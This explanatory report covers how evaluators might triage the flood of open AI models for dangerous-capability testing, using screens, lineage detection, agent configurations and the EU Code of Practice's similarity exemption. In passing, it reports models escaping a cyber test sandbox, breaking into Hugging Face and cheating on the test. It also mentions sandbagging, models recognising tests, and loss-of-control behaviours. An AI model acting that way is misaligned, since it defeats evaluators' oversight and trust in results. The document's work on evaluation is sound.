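# Choosing which AI models to test for dangerous capabilities when there are too many to test

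## Background: many models, few evaluators

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm or cause it on its own. AI developers, government institutes and independent testing firms run these evaluations, often in the last weeks before a model's release. They are most concerned about biological and chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. A thorough evaluation takes specialists weeks, but anyone can download millions of models from public websites, and more appear every day. Many of these are modified versions of other models. Evaluators therefore need a method of triage to decide which models get a full evaluation and in what order.

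### What makes a capability dangerous

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers who sign it can meet those duties. Signatories must always assess four risks. The first is that a model helps people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, either by making this easier for newcomers or by increasing the damage an attack could do. The second is large-scale, sophisticated cyberattack, for example through automated discovery of software flaws. The third is loss of control, which may come from models that deceive their overseers, copy themselves or resist changes to their goals. The fourth is the manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

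An impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm," under the working definition in Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Musheno pictures the pathway as a ladder up to a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The rungs are what the actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials and access. A state laboratory starts with most of its rungs in place and a lone novice with very few. AI can supply some of the missing ones, such as information, code, or advice when an experiment fails, but not others, such as enriched uranium. A model's danger therefore depends on the harm and the actor, so an evaluator has to specify both before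 measuring how much nearer the model brings that actor to that harm, compared with the tools the actor already had.

Two biology studies that CSIS cites show how much the choice of measure matters. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multistage procedure. These results can both be true, since carrying out a plan takes several more steps than writing it. The laboratory trial comes closer to measuring what matters, but it tested models from the middle of 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, and evaluators are very unlikely to repeat it for every new release.

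Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles because they can be carried out entirely on computers. According to CSIS, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported in May 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can finish unaided was doubling every few months. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts a very large public library of AI models. There they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. The evaluation was meant to measure only cyber capability, but it also produced a case of loss of control.

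### Full evaluations and screens

A *full evaluation* is an expert-led test of whether a model can materially help cause severe harm, with a serious effort to draw out its abilities. That effort, called elicitation, accounts for much of the difference between a full evaluation and an ordinary benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks. Models tend to do better with good prompts, tools, more computing time for each answer, and further training on relevant material. An evaluator who skips these steps may underestimate what a determined attacker could soon get the model to do. Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, elicitation must at least match what the relevant misusers could manage, and it must reproduce the tools and surrounding software that the model will probably run with. Evaluators must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below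 its real ability, by its own strategy or its maker's design.

A *screen* is a quick, usually automated test used to decide whether a model goes on to a full evaluation. The code provides for something similar. Throughout a model's life, signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which need not meet the standards for full ones, and they widen or deepen the assessment when the results call for it. A screening score is weaker evidence than a finding from a full evaluation, since a model may score high on a skill attackers already have, or score low only because nobody tried hard to get a better result.

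Screening tests also become less useful over time. By July 2026, many frontier models were scoring high on routine cyber tests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at the networking company Cisco, told Axios that when every model scores 95%, the companies may be training on the benchmark. Whatever the cause, a test on which every model scores 95% can't help evaluators decide which models an expert should look at.

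### How many models there are

Hugging Face lets anyone publish a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. People who download the weights can change them and publish the result as another model. They can make such a derivative by fine-tuning a model (training it further on chosen data), merging two models, or compressing a model to fit smaller hardware.

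In its spring survey, Hugging Face (2026) reported more than two million public models in 2025. Its mid-year survey, *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* (Hugging Face, 2026), published on 14 August, gave a newer count. Public model repositories rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to the Chinese business site 华尔街见闻 (2026) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which works out to about 2,500 more a day. The total had passed three million by the time Reynolds (2026) published the autumn survey, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, on 30 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月*.

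Qwen, the open model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, accounts for a surprising share of the growth. Constellation Research, an American analyst firm, quotes the summer survey's figures: 151,448 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones a day through the first seven months of the year. By the autumn survey the count had passed 170,000, about what that rate predicts. Other ways of counting give much larger numbers. In the spring, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives, or over 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag was included. Alibaba's own figure, which Fortune (2026) published a day after the summer survey, was more than 300,000, about twice the survey's count. Alibaba may count more loosely or include models on other sites. An evaluator who wants a list of Qwen derivatives therefore has to decide what belongs on it before testing anything.

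People no longer do all of this publishing by hand. Software that identified itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on the site in September 2026, according to 凤凰网, though that figure covers more than models. Automation has made variants cheaper to produce, but the cost of a full evaluation has not yet fallen comparably.

The totals overstate the problem because many of the models are small ones for search, tagging or document processing, which don't need a biologist to test whether they can plan an attack. Of all models on the site, 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The totals also understate the problem, because the site lists only what people choose to publish. It leaves out models that companies offer only through their own services, checkpoints that developers save during training, and the many combinations of tools and instructions with which any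 one model can run.

The best open models are also strong enough to deserve attention. 凤凰网 reported from the autumn survey that on some benchmarks they reach the scores of the best closed models two to five months later. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks, against 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leading model. The gap was far wider in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, while the open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and most of the open models scored below 10%. These tests measure useful work and provide little direct evidence about harm. If they are any guide, though, dangerous cyber ability is likely to appear among open models and their derivatives sooner than dangerous biological ability.

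### What one evaluation takes

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives at least 20 business days as an example of adequate time for most risks and methods. In that time, a team must be able to design or adapt a test, debug it, run it and analyse the results. The team should combine technical skill with knowledge of the harm in question. A doctorate, a published evaluation method or three years of relevant work would each be a sign of this expertise. The team also needs a computing budget that allows long runs and repeats, engineering support to catch the bugs and refusals that make a model look weaker than it is, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

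A team that spends 20 working days on each evaluation and never pauses will finish 12 in a year of about 250 working days. In the four weeks that one evaluation takes, at the rates above, developers and hobbyists add between 5,000 and 6,000 Qwen derivatives to Hugging Face, and about 70,000 models of all kinds. This comparison is rough because 20 days is a minimum and a model may need separate work for each kind of harm, but a team that has already built a test should need less time to run it on a second, similar model.

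In practice, evaluators often get less than the code's minimum. Some testers told Axios that they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one rate-limited connection to the model with other testers, and they reach the limit before they can finish a large test. Costs are also rising because bigger tests use more computing. Chris Canal, who heads the testing firm EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. Canal said that to build it responsibly, the firm would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

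In the same Axios article, Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed several of these problems, including short testing windows and rate limits, to the fact that companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily. Testers therefore "have to stay on their good side". Open-weight models avoid this problem once they are public, since evaluators can download them without permission, but testing them still requires staff and money for computing. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that outside testing should happen during training because a misaligned model could do harm before any release. That argument is reasonable after the July break-in, but testing during training would also lengthen the queue, because every checkpoint would become a candidate.

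The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appears to allow for a shortage of outside evaluators. A signatory that searches early for a qualified one but cannot appoint one may rely on its own tests, provided that it accounts for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

### Screening errors and a hypothetical case

A *false negative* is a dangerous model that a screen passes as harmless, and a *false positive* is a harmless model that it flags. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous models that the screen flags. *Specificity* is the share of harmless models that it passes. The *base rate* is the share of tested models that are dangerous.

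Suppose that evaluators run a screen with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% on 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous (a base rate of 2%). The screen flags 18 of the dangerous models and misses two. It also flags 49 of the 980 harmless models. So 67 models go on to a full evaluation, and 18 of them, or 27%, are dangerous. Fully evaluating the 49 false positives takes time and money, but it will correct those errors. The two false negatives will go uncorrected unless someone has a separate reason to look at those models again.

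The base rate on a public hub is probably far lower than 2%, which makes a big difference. The following example and all its numbers are invented.

| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Variants on the list | 100,000 |
| Distinct models among them | 20,000 |
| Truly dangerous models among the distinct ones | 20 |
| Full evaluations a year | 40 |

A *variant* is any version that differs from another in weights, precision, tools, prompts or computing budget. Most of the 100,000 are near-copies of others on the list, so only 20,000 count as distinct. The case also assumes that a full evaluation always gives the right answer, which is optimistic because models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when someone is testing them, as Chan told Axios. The 20 is the least certain number, because evaluators could learn the real one only by fully evaluating far more models than they have the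 capacity to test.

Forty evaluations of 20 business days each take 800 team-days, which would occupy three or four teams continuously for a year. If biology, cyber and loss of control each required a separate 20-day effort, evaluating 40 models a year would take about ten teams. At that rate, evaluators would need 2,500 years to test every entry on the list, or 500 years to test each distinct model once. If they chose 40 distinct models at random each year, they would find an average of 0.04 dangerous ones a year, or about one every 25 years.

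Suppose the evaluators first run the screen from the earlier example on all 20,000 distinct models. It again flags 18 of the 20 dangerous ones, but it also flags 5% of the 19,980 harmless ones, or 999. Fewer than 2% of the 1,017 flagged models are therefore dangerous. Forty chosen at random from this group would contain 0.7 dangerous models on average, about 18 times as many as with no screen. The evaluators would still have tested only 4% of the flagged models by the end of the year. To test them all in that time, they would need a screen that produced no more than 22 false positives. That requires a specificity of about 99.9%, which would be hard for a cheap test to achieve.

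## What counts as a separate model to test

The invented case had 100,000 variants but only 20,000 distinct models. To get from one number to the other, evaluators need a rule for when two variants differ enough to test separately. They can't rely on the names on a hub, because two repositories can hold identical weights, and one set of weights can perform very differently depending on the software around it. *Stemma* (2026), a paper on tracing where models come from, defines a "model instance" as an underlying model plus the configuration through which people use it. Evaluators always test instances rather than bare weights. A workable rule is to list an instance separately when its difference from one they have already assessed could plausibly change the result of a full evaluation.

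### Capability, willingness and means

A variant may differ from its parent in capability (what it can do when it attempts a task), willingness (how often it attempts the task instead of refusing), or means (the tools, accounts and computing budget it can use to act). These can change separately, so a test that doesn't distinguish them can give misleading results.

A model's refusals, for example, can hide high capability. In *DRYLAB-Bench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models to propose protein mutations for 30 hazardous purposes, and scored the proposals against other researchers' published laboratory measurements. Claude Fable 5 refused 87 of its 90 requests. On the few it answered, its proposals averaged 0.75 standard deviations above the mean measured mutation, well ahead of the average for all the models. With so few answers, the evidence that it is skilled is weak,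 but its refusals don't count as evidence that it lacks the skill. GPT-6 Astra's refusal rate varied between 50% and 90% depending on how the same tasks were worded, although its underlying ability can't have changed.

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a workflow for redesigning a viral protein. Seven refused every task, so the test didn't show what they could do. Training the refusals out of a capable model makes it more dangerous without teaching it anything new, and some people publish derivatives with the refusals removed.

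### How people make variants

| Variant | How someone makes it | What it is most likely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed copy | Store each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 instead of 16 | Capability, usually slightly downward; a lower running cost also buys more attempts |
| Adapter | Train a small set of added weights and leave the originals frozen | Willingness, or capability in a narrow area |
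| Full fine-tune | Continue training all the weights on chosen data | Capability and willingness, sometimes by a lot |
| Merge | Combine the weights of two or more models arithmetically | Capability and willingness, in ways that are hard to predict from the parents |
| Distilled model | Train a model on another model's outputs | Capability, which can pass to the new model without the refusals |
| Checkpoint | Save the weights at one point in training | Capability and willingness, as training proceeds |
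| Agent configuration | Connect unchanged weights to tools, instructions, memory and a computing budget | Means, and how much of the capability shows |

A model with seven billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, while a compressed, 4-bit copy of one such model, Mistral-7B, takes up 4.4 gigabytes (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*).

Fine-tuning can improve skills that evaluators worry about. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), researchers trained the open model Qwen3-14B on synthetic records of hacking attempts, then tested it on capture-the-flag tasks, in which a player has to exploit a flaw to reach a hidden string. The tuned model solved 7.7% of the tasks on the first attempt, compared with 2.0% for the original. Both scores are low by current standards, but fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the success rate.

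Checkpoints can differ just as much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks from start to finish. A list of product names would have counted the two checkpoints as one model.

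Merging is simple arithmetic. In one common method, the maker starts from the weights *B* of a base model and adds a share of what each fine-tune *Wᵢ* changed:

*W* = *B* + Σ λᵢ(*Wᵢ* − *B*)

The numbers λᵢ set how much each parent's weights contribute to the merged model's weights. The merged model's abilities need not be a blend of its parents' abilities, because a model's behaviour does not depend linearly on its weights.

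### Family trees

Hugging Face lets publishers tag a model with the name of its parent and the method used to derive it. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models and linked each derivative to its named parent. IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, is the root of a tree of 147 models over five generations. Eighteen of these derive directly from the base model, five through fine-tuning and the rest through compression. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have derivatives of their own. Other trees run to nearly 40 generations.

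To study inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the words in each model's record, such as its licence, languages and intended task, giving rarer words more weight. They used only the fine-tuning links for this part. Related models had more in common than random pairs, but two derivatives of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If each derivative had changed at random, the parent would have been the closest match for both. Derivatives seem instead to change in the same direction. For example, licences tended to become more permissive, and lists of supported languages tended to shrink towards English alone. The task label changed in 23% of parent–child pairs and the licence in 15%.

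All of these traits are labels written by people or their software, so siblings may look alike partly because the same fine-tuning library filled in their records. The study shows that family trees can be built at this scale, but it therefore can't show whether models inherit hacking skill or a tendency to refuse.

*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Tan and colleagues, which found that attack prompts tuned on a base model worked better on its derivatives than prompts tuned on unrelated models did. Fine-tuning a derivative leaves the parent's weights unchanged, so weaknesses pass only from parent to derivative. A known hole in a parent's safeguards is therefore a reason to suspect its derivatives, but a hole in one derivative may be new. Lineage alone does not show whether one model's test result can stand for its relatives.

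### Removing copies from the list

One count of Hugging Face covers the 20 organisations whose models have the most derivatives. It lists 423,899 derivatives in all.

| Type of derivative | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 225,716 | 53.2% |
| Fine-tune | 166,570 | 39.3% |
| Compressed copy | 25,655 | 6.1% |
| Merge | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 5,958 | 1.4% |

Adapters are even more common among Qwen derivatives, at 70%. The mix of models that people download is different. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to supervised fine-tunes, 16% to models with further pretraining and 4% to compressed copies.

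Dropping the compressed copies shortens the list by only 6%. Evaluators could also drop the derivatives of models from Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. These account for 38,823 entries, nearly all of them adapters. Together the two cuts remove about 64,000 entries, or 15% of the list. To get close to the 80% cut that the invented case needed, evaluators would also have to treat most adapters and light fine-tunes as near-copies. Looking for duplicates isn't enough to justify that, because it depends on what those variants can do.

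Even the modest cut depends on records that are often missing. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of models on the site name a parent. Some of the others are originals with no parent to name, but nobody knows how many. The two research groups also disagree on how many models have a descriptive page. Horwitz and colleagues report that fewer than half do, while Laufer and colleagues found one for 67%.

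Publishers also misstate which model theirs was built from, sometimes deliberately, and Hugging Face does not check the parent tag. Bin Adil and Aamir describe the 2024 Llama3-V project, which turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They also describe a 2025 dispute in which an anonymous group cited statistical similarities to argue that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen. Huawei denied it, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

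Merges cause a different problem because they have several parents, so a family that includes them is not a tree. Laufer and colleagues therefore left them out of their inheritance analysis. The zero in the table is almost certainly a classification error, since Mistral is one of the 20 organisations and people have published many merges of its models.

The same model can also appear on the list twice. The OECD's *Hugging Face Methodological note* says its model counts may include duplicates, because someone can download a model, alter it and upload it under a new identifier. Related models can also end up in different families. Developers usually publish each size of a model as its own base, so Laufer and colleagues' trees put the small and large versions of Qwen1.5 in separate families, even though one company released them as a series.

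### Inferring lineage from weights or behaviour

When records don't show which model another was derived from, evaluators can look for evidence in the models' weights. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays measurably close to its parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) used this to reconstruct a family graph of more than 500 models from weights alone.

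Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool that compares two models without downloading either one in full. It downloads 100 to 300 megabytes of samples from fixed positions in the weight files, so it compares the models at the same places. One of its measures is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A scan takes about two minutes, so scanning all 100,000 variants in the invented case would take about 139 days on one laptop or two weeks on ten, which is very little compared with what full evaluations would take.

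The tool's makers tested it on 13 models whose publishers had documented the parent. It picked the right parent all 13 times and made no false match in 107 wrong pairings. These results are good, but the test was small. If the trials are treated as independent, the results are still compatible with a false-match rate of almost 3% and a miss rate of about 20%. False matches are the more serious error for triage, because a missed link only leads to a duplicate test, while a false match could lead evaluators to skip a new model they think they have already assessed through its parent. The tool's thresholds suit triage because they favor avoiding false matches, which its makers wanted in order to prevent false accusations of copying.

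The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. For one merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, someone has to supply the candidate parents, and in this case the evidence was too weak for the tool to certify that the model was a merge at all. It also found no match for a model whose maker had added layers to the parent. No method that compares weights can detect distillation, because the new model need not share any weights with its teacher.

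Many models are available only through a company's service, which hides the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, showed that outputs can be enough to detect that one model was derived from another. They gave two models the same random prompts, counted how often both chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word), and checked whether the agreement was significantly higher than with a set of unrelated control models. On more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of the links they reported were real, and they found 80% to 90% of the real links. The largest of these models had four billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model, and nobody was trying to hide where the models came from. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) controls false matches more strictly by giving exact probabilities that a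 match arose by chance.

### Agent configurations

Agent configurations multiply much faster than uploads. Suppose a model can run with any of 5 tool sets, 4 computing budgets and 10 instruction sets. That gives 5 × 4 × 10 = 200 configurations, which would take five years to test at 40 full evaluations a year. The 20,000 distinct models in the invented case would have four million configurations in total. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the choice of configuration often affects results a good deal, so evaluators may not be able to test one and ignore the rest.

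Wang and colleagues scored the same models before and after giving them six biological design tools and up to four rounds of revision. The average score rose from 0.359 to 0.475 standard deviations above the mean measured mutation. The share of proposals that ranked among the most hazardous tenth of measured mutations rose less, from 21.4% to 23.5%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score improved by 0.21 and Claude Opus 5's by 0.004, while two models got slightly worse. Models that did badly without tools tended to gain more, so ranking models by their unaided scores would have missed some of the larger gains. The comparison runs without tools were too noisy to fully separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra rounds. The experiment also used low reasoning effort where the developer allowed a choice, so it may understate what a determined user could get.

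**Scaffolding.** A scaffold, or harness, is the software that feeds a model its context, runs its tools and controls when it stops. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro with a standard scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one model's scores varied by 27.4 percentage points across five scaffolds. Some of that variation came from how the scaffolds were connected to the benchmark. One scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

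Similar failures show up in biology. When Cai and colleagues had models run a protein-design program, the open model DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.29 out of 1 and often quit before calling any tools. Excluding the runs where it quit raised its average to 0.97, and the same exclusion raised Kimi K2's from 0.48 to 0.96. Leaving out bad runs makes a model look better than it is, but someone misusing an agent would tell it to continue if they saw it quit early.

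Some of the measured variation between scaffolds is noise. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 26.7 points. That was a difference of four tasks out of 15, and the noise from running each task only once was about two tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) gives the best reason not to worry too much about scaffolds. Across many benchmarks, it found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds.

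But that estimate assumes that a scaffold helps or hurts every model equally. *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that a scaffold can help some models and hurt others, and these opposite effects cancel out in an average. How much the choice of scaffold affects the ranking of models also depends on the test. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely different scaffolds agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on one benchmark to 0.85 on another. A single scaffold may be good enough for a rough ranking on some tests, but it is a poor basis for declaring a particular model harmless.

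Most of these experiments used ordinary office or programming tasks. For hacking, *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) compared several scaffolds on the same model and concluded that combining them works best. Attackers can also combine scaffolds, so an evaluator's list of configurations will never be complete.

**Computing budget.** A low score on a small token budget may only mean that the evaluator stopped too soon. The clearest evidence on a dangerous skill comes from McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, who let ten models use up to 50 million tokens on each attempt at 71 capture-the-flag tasks. All ten were still improving when they reached the limit. Newer models generally made better use of large budgets, so small budgets probably underestimate models more as they advance. The effect varies by subject. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million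 tokens added almost 12 points on hard mathematics problems, but a budget hundreds of times the usual one added only 0.3 points on medical questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on offensive security tasks but brought no meaningful gain on defensive ones.

Budget is also the easiest factor to remove from the 200 configurations. Evaluators can run each task once with the largest budget, record at what point the model succeeds, and read off the scores it would have had with smaller budgets. This method, which both studies used, reduces the 200 configurations to 50. Varying one remaining factor at a time from a baseline would need only 14 (the baseline, four other tool sets and nine other instruction sets), but it would miss combinations that work unusually well together, and the scaffold experiments suggest that such combinations exist.

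### Three hard cases

A compressed copy of an assessed model should normally share its parent's entry. Compression adds no knowledge, and the lower running cost matters little if the original evaluation used a generous budget. However, it can be hard to confirm that a file is only a compressed copy. At 4 bits and below, Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can't distinguish a compressed copy from a light fine-tune, because rounding errors and light training move the weights by similar amounts. This matters because a light fine-tune may be enough to remove refusals. Evaluators can often check by compressing the parent with the same software and comparing the files. If they tested the parent with its refusals removed, they need not worry much about whether the copy is more willing to carry out dangerous requests.

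*A merge of two assessed models.* A merge needs its own entry because it might combine the knowledge of one parent with the compliance of the other. Suppose one parent knows a lot of virology but refuses dangerous requests, and the other knows little but refuses nothing. Evaluators who tested both with their safeguards on could have cleared both. The parents' results still help evaluators decide how urgently to test the merge, especially if the parents were tested without safeguards, because then the main open question is whether merging has added capability. Merges are also popular enough to matter. Horwitz and colleagues report that merged language models have on average 30% more influence than comparable unmerged ones, measured by the downloads of their descendants.

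An assessed model that is newly connected to a biological design tool should count as separate for biological risk, unless the first evaluation already included comparable tools. The earlier cyber result can probably stand. Because the weights are identical, every lineage method would find a perfect match, and a program for removing duplicates would delete the new entry. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that an agent and a tool together may have capabilities that are not apparent when evaluators test either alone, and recommends assessing them in combination. The uneven gains that Wang and colleagues measured support this, since nobody could have predicted them from the unaided scores.

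Hubs don't list agent configurations, so evaluators would have to hear about the new connection from the developer or the user. Otherwise, they would have to assume from the start that people will connect such tools to the model, and include them in the first test.

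## Judging a family of models by one member

An evaluator who has fully tested one model can justify applying the result to related models in two ways. The first is inheritance, where a model needs less testing because it closely resembles one that has already passed. The second is bounding, where the evaluator prepares and tests the most dangerous version of a model that anyone is likely to make, and clears the whole family if even that version can't do serious harm. Inheritance requires a comparison for each new model, whereas a single bound could cover thousands of derivatives, including some that don't exist yet.

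### Arguing from a similar model

The inheritance argument has three premises:

1. The reference model has had a full evaluation, and its risk was acceptable.
2. The new model resembles the reference in everything that affects that risk.
3. Models that are alike in those respects carry about the same risk.

If all three hold, the new model's risk is acceptable too, and evaluators can spend their time elsewhere. Toxicologists reason in much the same way when they judge an untested chemical by a similar one. The third premise is hard to dispute if "everything that affects the risk" really means everything. But evaluators can only compare a limited list of traits, so the claim of similarity is usually the weakest part of the argument.

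The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* bases its rule about "similarly safe or safer" models on this argument. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* is an online edition of the relevant part of the code. The rule applies to each risk separately, so a model might count as similar to its reference model for manipulation but not for cyberattack.

A model must meet three requirements to serve as a reference. First, its developer must have completed the full process of assessing and reducing its risks, found them acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office, unless the model was already on the market when the code came out in 2025. Second, the company making the comparison must know enough about the reference's design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. Under the code, a company is presumed to know enough about its own models, but for another developer's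 model it needs all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the reference's risks are unacceptable.

The exception for older models weakens the first premise, because some reference models may never have had the assessment the argument relies on. When the code came out, the chairs who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. All three are old enough to be exempt from the assessment requirement. Newer frontier models are much more capable, but a developer could still use one of the three as the reference for a small new model.

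The company must then show three things about the new model:

- It can't reasonably foresee a materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- On light benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
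- It knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and has no other grounds to think the risk is higher.

The company also has to leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement error and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. The code doesn't specify how wide. A developer can't choose a sensible margin without some idea of how well light benchmarks predict danger.

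A model that passes is exempt from testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. After release, the developer also doesn't have to give outsiders free access to the most capable version, its written reasoning, or the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer must still run internal evaluations but needn't repeat earlier work that remains valid. The exemption saves outside experts' time, but it also removes the people most likely to notice if the developer's claim of similarity is wrong.

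If the reference later loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious danger in it, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete everything it skipped. Six months seems reasonable for a model the developer can withdraw, but an open model could have thousands of derivatives by then.

Apertus 1.5 shows how strict the benchmark condition is. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pair of open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, that Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre made by continuing the training of Apertus 1.0. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the smaller model's score rose from 51.4% to 53.5% and the larger one's from 54.9% to 56.7%. If the makers had wanted to use version 1.0 as the reference for biological risk, they might have been able to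 dismiss those increases as minor. But the new models also score higher than the old ones on nearly every general benchmark, accept images and audio, and use tools better, and the makers would have had to show that none of this materially raised the risk. Most successors would have the same difficulty, since developers release them because they are better. The condition is much easier to meet for compressed copies and smaller models in the same family.

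Small increases can also add up. If each version scored one point above its reference and then became the reference for the next, the tenth would score ten points above the model that somebody assessed. The code makes this harder by requiring a reference to have completed the full assessment, which a model that relied on exemptions arguably hasn't done. But it doesn't explicitly forbid such a chain, so evaluators who borrow the test should always compare a new model with the last one that was fully evaluated.

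Evaluators would have to borrow this comparison, because the code binds only the companies that sign it. The chairs expected the underlying legal duties to apply to about 5 to 15 developers, so almost nobody who uploads a fine-tune to Hugging Face will have run the comparison. The information needed to run it is often missing too. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the site. All but two had a descriptive page, but publishers rarely disclosed in any standard way how other models had influenced theirs, for example by supplying training data. More popular models did not have more thorough safety documentation. Many derivatives may have "no known differences" only because nobody has compared them with the original model.

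### What ordinary fine-tuning changes

The benchmark condition covers only capabilities, so a derivative that has lost all its refusals could score the same as its parent and pass. Only the condition about known differences would catch this, and only if the developer has measured the safeguards or has reason to expect them to change. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning give developers good reason to expect such a change.

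In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two general question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions removed. They repeated each run with five random seeds, which set the randomness in training, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests, on topics such as hate speech, crime and unqualified medical advice, and measured how many the models fulfilled.

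Fine-tuning on the ordinary data made both models substantially more compliant in every case. The amount varied even when the researchers changed only things that a developer would consider unimportant. In the most extreme case, checkpoints made from the same model, data and settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. Some of that spread came from randomness in the answers, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different results. An evaluator who tests one fine-tuned model to judge similar ones needs a margin that covers both sources of variation, and nine points is too large to count as the "negligible" error that the EU test allows.

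The training data affected compliance more than fine-tuning itself did. When Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers with answers the model had generated itself, compliance rose far less, and in one case it fell at first. The training data may therefore be a simple clue to which fine-tuned models to test first. A model fine-tuned on material unlike its own output deserves more suspicion, even if the material is harmless. But the study covered only two small models and two datasets, too few to establish a general rule.

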